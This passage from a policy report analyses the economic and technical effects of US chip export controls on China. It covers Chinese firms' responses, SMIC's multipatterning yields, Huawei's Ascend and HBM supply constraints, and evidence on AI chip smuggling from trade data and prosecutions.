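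Estimates of larger future losses come from a model rather than observed sales. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, models the loss of all American chip sales to China. Those sales were $77 billion in 2024, about half of what China bought. The model divides them among the remaining suppliers in proportion to their existing shares. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and Chinese firms $9 billion. Milder scenarios cut American sales in China by 50, 25 or 10 percent.

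In the simulation, American chip companies also spend $14 billion (24 percent) less on research and development (R&D). Long assumes that R&D stays at 17.7 percent of revenue, so it has to fall by the same proportion as sales. The simulated job losses (more than 80,000 in the industry and almost 500,000 in the businesses it supports) follow from lost revenue in a similar way.

As Long says, the full scenario is far broader than the rules in force because it covers every kind of chip. It also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule. This assumption matters most for Taiwan, which gains $8.3 billion in logic-chip sales in the simulation, whereas Bonnet and colleagues found that Taiwan's chip exports to China fell. The simulation is best read as an upper range for what American firms could lose if Washington banned all sales and let its allies keep selling.

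Whether such losses count against the controls is disputed. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, an exchange published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Macchiavelli argues that the controls harm the companies whose technology they are meant to protect. Macchiavelli, one of the four economists behind the New York Fed study, also argues that the controls make China less dependent on the United States and so reduce American leverage.

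Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accept that the controls reduced sales but argue, in reply to Macchiavelli, that the relevant measure is the companies' relative position. They consider a lost sale to Huawei less harmful than a foreign rival that fills the gap, helps China reach the frontier sooner and lets Chinese products compete with American ones worldwide. They also ask whether China, which sought self-sufficiency before the controls, would have advanced faster without them.

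Their standard is the better one for a policy about technological rivalry, but it doesn't always favour the controls. For equipment, the trade data show European and Japanese toolmakers gaining ground in China while American ones stood still. Girishankar and Borman warn about this outcome, which is why they want allies to act together. For AI chips, no foreign company has replaced Nvidia in China on a similar scale. The rivals there are Chinese, and their gains depend on how many chips they can make. Lost revenue also matters under this standard if it reduces R&D. Bonnet and colleagues cite a study by Anwar and others in which American suppliers of restricted products innovated less, so the two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests.

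### How Chinese firms responded

Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms lost American suppliers and replaced them largely with Chinese ones. The total number of suppliers did not change significantly, but the Chinese share rose. Revenue also grew at non-American companies that already sold to the listed firms, and it grew more at those in countries allied with the United States. They mention ASML, which kept selling machines to China for years before the Dutch government stopped some sales.

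Company accounts are a better guide than supplier counts to whether replacement components are any good. A firm that swaps an American component for a Chinese one that fails twice as often has the same number of suppliers as before, but it should sell less.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared the accounts of 149 Chinese firms on the Entity List with those of unlisted Chinese firms in the same industries between 2012 and 2024. Albertson and colleagues work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. They found that, on average over five years, listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. The fall in revenue grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure includes only firms listed before 2020. Profits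 and the ratio that shows whether a firm can pay its debts did not change significantly.

Albertson and colleagues offer three possible reasons why restricting what a firm can buy would reduce its sales. The firm's products may get worse without American parts, customers may avoid it because they now consider it risky, or it may be unable to fill its orders. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

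The 149 firms are a small part of the 1,227 on the list, and each needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, so companies that closed soon afterwards are missing. The firms are also not typical of the companies that matter most for AI. Before listing, they averaged about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) in revenue and about 640 employees. Huawei's revenue runs to hundreds of billions of yuan and would have made the average much higher, so the sample apparently doesn't include it. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether listed firms moved business into new companies that were not on the list. If a firm did, its accounts would show a collapse even though the work continued elsewhere. The suspended American rule on affiliates was a response to this kind of evasion.

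A firm can shrink and still innovate more. The best evidence on innovation comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies an older control. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 products, but BIS removed 18 after public comments. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported products on the final list of 59 with firms that had imported only the 18 that BIS dropped.

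The restricted firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent relative to the comparison firms. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. The restricted firms' R&D spending rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Their applications in fields unrelated to the controlled goods also rose, by 42 percent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their applications for patents related to those goods by 361 percent, while their other patenting hardly changed.

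That last increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, from a base of about 0.02, so a typical supplier still applied very rarely. Liu and colleagues also had to infer who supplied whom from tax records that begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule. The other results are stronger, though not all equally so. When the researchers matched each restricted firm with a similar comparison firm, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in R&D spending did not. Most of the innovation results were uncertain under another method that needs complete records for every firm, probably because it excluded so much of the sample. To check that firms weren't simply copying foreign inventions, the researchers looked at patents that the Chinese authorities later granted, and these rose too.

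More patents don't mean that the restricted firms replaced the input they lost. Their sales fell by about 3 percent, and the data end in 2013, so they don't show whether the research ever led to competitive products. The goods controlled in 2007 were also far easier to make than an EUV machine or a stack of HBM. The study supports the claim that controls raise Chinese research effort, but it provides little evidence about how soon that effort produces results at the frontier.

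Several later studies of the Entity List, which Albertson and colleagues summarise, also find more patents and higher R&D intensity, meaning R&D as a share of sales. That measure can mislead when sales are falling, because it can rise even if a firm spends less on R&D. A firm that spends 10 million yuan on R&D from revenue of 100 million has an intensity of 10 percent. If its revenue falls to 42 million and its R&D spending to 8 million, the intensity rises to 19 percent.

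Earnings calls can reveal companies' stated reasons for their decisions, which accounts and patents can't. In their study of these calls, Maggiori and his co-authors counted an R&D increase only if the firm itself attributed it to export controls. In more recent slides, Maggiori sorts the Chinese firms' reasons into three groups. Some firms want to build the blocked technology themselves, and some want to redesign their products so that they no longer need it. Others were never cut off from anything and are doing research because Chinese customers now want a domestic supplier.

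This last group of firms matters for judging the controls because the controls benefit them. A Chinese toolmaker that could not win orders against Applied Materials in 2018 may now find a factory willing to test its machines and report the faults, help that a subsidy alone doesn't provide. Chinese technology firms also told investors that they were turning to Samsung and to suppliers in Vietnam and Malaysia for some of their chips, consistent with the shift in the supplier data.

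Executives may exaggerate their research plans on earnings calls, although Maggiori and his co-authors got similar results from outside analysts' reports. A more serious problem is that the calls reveal little about many of the firms under controls. Only a quarter of the Chinese firms on American control lists ever mentioned export controls in the documents that Maggiori matched to them. Huawei, which has no publicly traded shares, holds no earnings calls.

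## How far Chinese-made chips replace foreign ones

Research spending and new domestic suppliers matter for AI only if Chinese factories make good processors in large numbers. SMIC doesn't report its output at the most advanced nodes, and Huawei doesn't disclose how many of its Ascend AI processors it ships. Researchers therefore estimate both from teardowns, machine purchases and memory supplies, and their estimates differ widely.

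### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

An immersion DUV machine shines light through a layer of water onto the wafer. In one exposure it can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next. The finest layers of a 7 nm chip need lines 30 to 40 nanometres apart.

SMIC closes the gap by turning one printed line into four. The machine prints coarse lines. Other tools coat them with a thin film, etch the film off everywhere except the sides of each line, and then remove the line itself. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, which halves the spacing. A second round of coating and etching halves it again.

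Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on its newest process, N+3. They worked out that SMIC splits a pattern spaced at 128 nanometres down to 32 nanometres to form the silicon ridges that carry current through the transistors.

Each round of patterning adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and every later exposure must line up with earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Any error can ruin the die. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen layers need double or quadruple patterning with DUV. A Chinese factory therefore uses 1.5 to 2 times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

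SMIC's N+3 process is denser than many people expected. It fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV for a few layers, fits 107.7 million. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, so calling it a 5 nm process, as people often do, is generous. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre.

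Further progress with DUV will be slow. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, and doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines in production before 2030. The experts in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubt that going much further with DUV would make economic sense.

### Why large dies suffer most

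Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. The simplest formula for yield, the share of dies that work, is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die, D is the number of defects per unit of area, and e is about 2.718.

LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* cites an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen who put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 60 to 70 percent in mid-2025, up from under 40 percent in late 2023. The estimate came from a discussion of phones, whose processors are small. If 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, the formula gives 0.26 defects per square centimetre. A 60 percent yield on the 800-square-millimetre dies in Nvidia's B200 gives about 0.06 for TSMC. The table applies these two defect rates to three Huawei dies.

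| Die | Area, mm² | Dies per wafer | Yield at SMIC's rate | Good dies | Yield at TSMC's rate | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone processor | 137 | 460 | 70% | 320 | 92% | 420 |
| Ascend 950 (needs two) | 400 | 140 | 35% | 50 | 77% | 110 |
| Ascend 910C (needs two) | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 | 65% | 52 |

These yields are calculated, and real ones can be higher because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. SMIC's calculated yield is three-quarters of TSMC's for a phone chip but about a quarter for the largest Ascend die, which explains much of the disagreement between published figures. Asia Times traces one common figure, less than a third of TSMC's yield, to a Financial Times report on 7 nm chips, while an Asia Society article gives about a third for 5 nm. The consultant Sam Wang, whom LaPedus quotes, modelled a phone chip and two AI chips and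 got yields of 46 to 25 percent at 7 nm and 36 to 15 percent at 5 nm.

Huawei seems to have switched to smaller dies to get more processors from each wafer. Its 2025 chip, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 chip, the 950, has two of about 400. At the calculated yields, one wafer supplies enough dies for 7 910C processors or 25 950 processors.

The American Enterprise Institute and the Asia Society both report that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's. This is probably the cost per wafer, because a yield of a third would by itself triple the cost of each working die. With a 45 percent premium per wafer and the yields in the table, a working die for the 950 would cost about three times as much at SMIC as at TSMC.

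At a 45 percent premium over TSMC's $17,000 price, a wafer would cost about $25,000, and the two dies in a 950 would cost about $1,000. That is about 5 percent of the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI expects the better version of the 950 to sell for. Low yield therefore matters less for the price of a Chinese chip than for the number of wafers and machine hours it uses.

### From wafers to Ascend processors

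Estimates of how many wafers China can process at 7 nm and below differ by a factor of three. TD Cowen put SMIC's capacity at about 20,000 a month in mid-2025, of which Huawei had bought about 15,000. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that output was below 20,000 in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated 45,000 for the end of 2025 and 60,000 for 2026, and called these figures conservative. The estimates may differ partly because some count installed capacity and others count finished wafers.

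Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. About 1.07 million of the 2026 total will be 950s and 430,000 will be 910Cs. If 80 percent of processors survive packaging, the rate Epoch AI uses in its model, the 950s would need about 4,400 wafers a month at the yields above. The 910Cs would need another 6,300 if SMIC made all their dies, though Huawei also had TSMC dies in stock. Together they would need roughly half of the lowest capacity estimate and less than a fifth of the highest.

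How far Chinese-made chips can replace foreign ones depends heavily on yield. If SMIC did no better than in 2023, when its yield on a phone chip was 40 percent, only 7 percent of the 950's dies would work. Making the 950s alone would then take about 23,000 wafers a month, more than the total capacity in the lower estimates.

The number of lithography machines does not seem to limit production. Chinese companies probably bought about 90 immersion DUV machines in 2024 alone, and the American Enterprise Institute calculates that these could process several million 7 nm wafers. An output of 20,000 wafers a month would require only 240,000 a year. However, the calculation starts from a theoretical maximum speed, and many of the machines make older chips. The institute's inference that the machines already in China can supply Huawei's needs is sound, but production also requires etching and inspection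 tools, which can run short too.

New factories also take time to affect supply. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from wafer start to finished package, according to Tom's Hardware, so most of the processors Huawei ships in 2026 began as wafers in 2025 or early 2026.

### From a shortage of dies to a shortage of memory

Until 2025, Huawei's main difficulty was making enough logic dies, so it obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC, in violation of the export controls, and used them while SMIC built up production. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, which it could not have done without the TSMC dies.

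By September 2025 Patel and colleagues judged that SMIC could make enough dies and that the supply of HBM had become the limit on production. China had stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung sold 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 ban. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. This may be the best evidence of what China lacked most at the time, since Beijing had good reason to ask for whatever was scarcest.

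China's largest maker of memory, CXMT, has little experience with HBM. Its ordinary memory is good. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT chips in some of Huawei's best phones, about one generation behind the Samsung chips in others. But HBM also requires drilling connections through thinned dies and stacking them without breaking any, and CXMT needs different tools for this. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, and that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends without more foreign memory.

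Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 makes it possible to check that forecast.

| Memory | Processor | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile and from smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The forecast for Chinese HBM seems to have been about right, but Epoch AI's estimate is not an independent check because it uses wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which published the forecast. The forecast for total output was too low because Huawei redesigned its product. Half of the Ascends use a cheaper kind of memory, similar to that in phones, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. Chinese suppliers could therefore provide the memory for about two-thirds of the processors,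 but only 16 percent have Chinese HBM.

Even the 16 percent may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. If CXMT's production is later than Epoch AI assumes, Huawei either made fewer 950DTs or relied more on foreign memory.

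Logic dies may be getting scarce again. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than design. Cambricon, Huawei's closest Chinese rival, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and needs the same wafers and memory as Huawei. Judging by prices, memory still appears to be the bottleneck. Chinese AI chip companies raised their prices by up to 50 percent in two months, which CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) attributes to the rising cost of memory from foreign makers.

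Packaging has attracted less attention because China has several large packaging companies. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will limit Huawei until 2028 and says its figures are upper bounds if packaging or logic turns out to be scarcer. It expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. After that, the weak performance of each processor would limit Huawei more than the memory shortage.

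### Huawei's processors and clusters beside Nvidia's

The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H200 or its H100, which dates from 2022. With 4-bit numbers, which companies increasingly use to run trained models, it performs 2,000 trillion operations a second, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300.

The two versions of the 950 differ only in their memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes, read at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the older 910C. Huawei sells it for the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the whole prompt and calculation speed matters most. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes, read at 4 terabytes a second, half the B300's speed. It suits the second stage, when the model writes its answer piece by piece and the chip has to read its memory again for each piece. At rough prices of $20,000 for the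 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker processors by linking more of them. IEEE ComSoc reports that Huawei's chairman, Xu, acknowledged that a single Ascend can't match Nvidia's chips, but said Huawei's clusters, or SuperPoDs, were the most powerful in the world. The version due at the end of 2026 connects 8,192 Ascends, whereas one of Nvidia's racks connects 72 processors. On paper, one SuperPoD equals about 17 racks of B300s.

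The comparison makes Huawei's system look better than it is. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 processors can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Distant processors in Huawei's SuperPoD communicate through several shared layers of switches, which can become congested. Whether this matters depends on the model and on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements outsiders need to judge this. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Ascends.

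Large clusters also use a lot of electricity, and SMIC's process increases the amount. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's small, low-power phone core is 20 percent faster on whole-number calculations than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030, and draws 1 watt compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. Some of this gap comes from Apple's better design and the rest from TSMC's newer processes, which let transistors switch quickly at a lower voltage. Repeated printing on old machines doesn't provide that benefit.

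Analysts compare chip output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing performance. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips equal 880,000 H100s, while the 5.9 million chips it expects from Nvidia equal 23 million. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and each has about a seventh of the processing performance. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, its output is 6 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

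### Who supplies China's AI chip market

Chinese companies' share of their own market has grown much faster than their share of the world's computing power. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that they would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. In June, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

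Nvidia's sales in China did not stay at zero, because it later sold some chips there under licence. Forecasts of Huawei's output were also wrong. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report published by Gulf News, included a forecast of 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at 430,000, because the stock of suitable foreign memory was running out and Huawei had moved on to the 950.

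A rising domestic market share is weak evidence that Chinese chips are replacing foreign ones. If Chinese firms buy a million foreign chips and half a million domestic ones, the domestic share is a third. If foreign sales then stop and domestic sales stay the same, the share rises to 100 percent, although the country gets no more domestic chips than before and much less computing power. The share also depends on the unit of measurement. A market split equally between H200s and Ascend 950s would be half domestic by number of chips but one-third domestic by processing performance.

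Part of the rise also comes from government pressure. According to CSIS, Beijing has encouraged firms to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and plans to cap imports of advanced ones. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that the apparent lack of interest in Nvidia's H20 came from this pressure rather than companies' own preferences. Epoch AI likewise finds that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

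The roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output in H100-equivalents, which shows how much computing power Beijing is prepared to give up.

### Whether the controls hastened localisation

CSIS argues that the controls mainly sped up China's switch to domestic products. For decades companies resisted Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips and tools because foreign ones were better, but the threat of being cut off made them more willing to switch. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10 to 15 percent before the controls to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, above the official target of 30. In etching and film deposition it reached 40 percent. Domestic chips, however, met only about 30 percent of China's demand in 2025, against a target of 70.

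According to the Asia Society's article, however, Beijing's push for self-sufficiency began before the controls. In its account, the controls forced Chinese firms to use inferior hardware at a critical time and left them short of computing power. Zhipu AI, for example, cut daily sign-ups for its coding service to 20 percent of their earlier level because its servers were overloaded.

Both accounts can be partly true, since CSIS is mainly concerned with how quickly customers switched and the Asia Society with the quality of the chips they switched to. They still disagree about how much switching would have happened anyway and whether it will eventually produce competitive chips.

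Comparing types of chipmaking tool could show whether the controls drove localisation. If they did, the domestic share should have risen earliest and fastest for the tools that Washington and its allies restricted. CSIS notes that no comprehensive data on the pace of localisation exist, and it sees the shift most clearly in older types of chip, which the controls mostly don't cover. It attributes this to precaution against future bans, but subsidies would have the same effect. CSIS also notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 after the controls, but this doesn't help isolate their effect, because the main rule took effect only in October of that year and the whole industry was entering a slump.

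If the controls were the main cause of localisation, Washington's decision to relax them and allow sales of the H20 and then the H200 should have slowed it. Instead, Beijing discouraged purchases and held back imports. This is good evidence that selling chips to China now will not reverse its localisation policy. It doesn't show that Beijing would have acted the same way if there had never been a ban, and before 2022 it let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely.

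Chinese AI chipmakers appear to be limited by supplies rather than customers. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, and describes the sanctions as giving it a captive market. The capacity figure includes SMIC's many older production lines, but together with the queue for 7 nm wafers and the rising price of AI chips, it suggests that Huawei and its rivals can sell whatever they make. Customers who turn to Chinese companies because they can't buy from Nvidia therefore raise those companies' prices and profits more than their output, at least for now.

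SMIC's profits, which pay for new factories, have grown quickly. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes observers who call domestic substitution irreversible whatever Washington does. But SMIC credited its record quarter to power-management, speciality memory and controller chips for AI systems, not to AI processors.

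Huawei's phones offer evidence that the controls helped SMIC, but also that they set Huawei back. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until the controls cut it off in 2020. It then became a large customer for SMIC's 7 nm chips while SMIC was learning to make them. SMIC's yield rose from under 40 percent to 60 or 70 percent, probably in large part because of those orders, which would otherwise have gone to TSMC. But TSMC was already making Huawei's best phone processor on a 5 nm process in 2020, and six years later SMIC's N+3 process is still less dense.

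## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Chinese chipmakers seem to sell every AI processor they can make, so a Chinese company that wants more computing power has to get it from foreign chips. Apart from the chips that Washington licenses, it can buy chips smuggled into China, or rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over a network (remote access). Smuggling breaks US law, while renting generally did not until November 2026.

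Smugglers hide their shipments, so researchers study smuggled chips through customs records, indictments, audits and purchase files. Owners of chips rented abroad usually import them openly and keep them in known buildings, but outsiders seldom see the contracts that name the users.

Claims about smuggling also differ in legal weight. Officials and journalists make allegations that no court has tested. A charge means prosecutors think they can prove a crime, and a conviction requires a guilty plea or a verdict. Convictions so far cover a small part of the smuggling that researchers believe has taken place.

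### Comparing two countries' customs records

A shipment between two countries should appear twice in trade statistics, as an export in the sender's records and as an import in the receiver's. Researchers compare these mirror statistics to look for smuggling. Suppose a trader in Malaysia sends $10 million of AI servers to China. If he declares them to Malaysian customs as $100,000 of cables, and the buyer tells Chinese customs the truth, China's figure will exceed Malaysia's by $9.9 million. The buyer often has less reason to lie, because the offence under the American ban is the export.

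In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values don't, but that explains a difference of a few percent, not a sixfold one.

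The gap between China's import figures and its trading partners' export figures doesn't prove smuggling. China generally records imports by country of origin, whereas exporting countries often record the goods' next destination. If a Hong Kong trader resells a Malaysian-made server to a buyer in mainland China, China can record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The customs codes also don't show whether a server contains AI chips.

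Mirror statistics probably miss most of the smuggling. If both parties misdescribe the goods, the export and import records match. Goods that nobody declares appear in neither record. Trade-in-value-added tables don't help either, because they remove re-exports.

### What prosecutors have charged and proved

Court records are more reliable because prosecutors must name the goods, the dates and the people. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) covers four US cases from November 2025 to October 2026 that together involve eleven defendants and about $974 million of chips, servers and payments.

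| Case | Made public | Value | What the value counts | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | November 2025 | $3.9 million | Payments received from China | Charges filed |
| Hao Global, Houston | December 2025 | $160 million | H100 and H200 chips exported or nearly exported | Owner pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro employees and a broker | March 2026 | At least $510 million | Servers sent on to China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
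| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | October 2026 | Over $300 million | Servers containing restricted chips | Indictment |

The total mixes money received, goods delivered and goods that agents stopped, so it is a rough guide to the scale of the cases, not a count of chips that reached China. In the Tampa case, for example, the defendants allegedly exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before agents intercepted 50 H200s.

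The four cases follow a similar pattern. A company with little visible business bought the hardware, false papers hid the real buyer, and the goods passed through a third country. Janford Realtor presented itself as an estate agency, but prosecutors say it had never completed a property deal. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the paperwork in a Los Angeles case looked valid when the goods left because the stated destinations did not then require a licence.

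The October 2026 case contains the most direct claim about the buyer. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), an FBI official alleges that the defendant sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI technology to the Chinese government. Prosecutors have yet to prove this.

In the largest case, prosecutors allege that three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent at least $510 million worth on to China. A Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The former head of its Taiwan business remains at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

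The charges leave about $2 billion of these servers unexplained. The buyer was reportedly a Thai company. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. It is hard to see where a little-known company would have found that much capacity, so it is plausible that more than $510 million worth left the country, but no prosecutor has charged anyone with that.

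Charges can also fail. EconoTimes reports guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. It adds a fifth US case and counts 14 defendants in all.

Other governments have also brought cases. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes the supposed central figure as a senior Nvidia manager. This is the first known indictment of someone who worked for the company. EconoTimes reports that 74 servers allegedly entered China, or about 590 chips if each held the usual eight. In Singapore the head of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation, according to Grunewald. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national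 over 917 servers.

Purchase records can identify the buyers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report by the research organisation C4ADS, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It identified university purchases as one of the ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) also found blacklisted universities among the buyers. Such records are good evidence that a chip reached a particular user, but they rarely show who broke the law along the way. They also cover only public buyers, so they miss companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which don't publish tenders.

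### How many chips get through

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that is discovered, so an estimate of the whole trade has to allow for undetected cases. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 225,000 a year. An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

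To allow comparison with these estimates, the table converts the sums of money in the court and customs records into chips. It uses a price of about $34,000 per chip, the average for servers imported by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers on a large scale.

| Evidence | Value | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Four US cases, November 2025 to October 2026 | $974 million | About 29,000 |
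| Gap between Chinese and Malaysian records, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion | About 95,000 |
| Shipments that a Megaspeed executive allegedly helped arrange | $7.5 billion | About 240,000 (as reported) |
| Estimate cited by CSET, 2024–25 | – | Over 450,000 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some chips twice. If the CSET figure is right, the four US cases cover about 6 percent of the trade and the customs gap about a fifth. The third row is an allegation reported by The Information, a technology news site, based on two people who know the executive. Nobody has published documents that would confirm it.

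Most of the gap between 29,000 and 450,000 is an inference about undetected smuggling. The inference is reasonable because the known cases involve ordinary methods and fairly careless companies, and more careful smugglers would be harder to find. But it can't be checked closely, and the true figure could plausibly be half or twice as large.

Few people now dispute that AI chips are being smuggled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of this, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he conceded, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

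### Prices inside China

If smugglers brought in as many chips as Chinese companies wanted, competition would push the Chinese price down towards the foreign price plus the cost of moving them. A large premium is therefore a sign that chips are scarce despite the smuggling.

One of the few detailed prices comes from disputed documents. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing records that Bloomberg obtained. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, supposedly agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in western China in August 2026 for 432 million yuan ($65 million). That is about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimates is 4.5 times the American rate.

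The servers' owner, a drone distributor, borrowed 200 million yuan to buy them, or about $940,000 per server. At roughly $40,000 per B300, the eight chips in a server would cost $320,000 abroad, before counting the rest of the server. The owner therefore seems to have paid a large premium. If the loan covered only part of the price, each server cost more than $940,000.

Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate, that it has no business relationship with the owner, and that it did not take part in the financing or approve it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia and Super Micro said they do not deal with the companies involved, and Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone held a US export licence.

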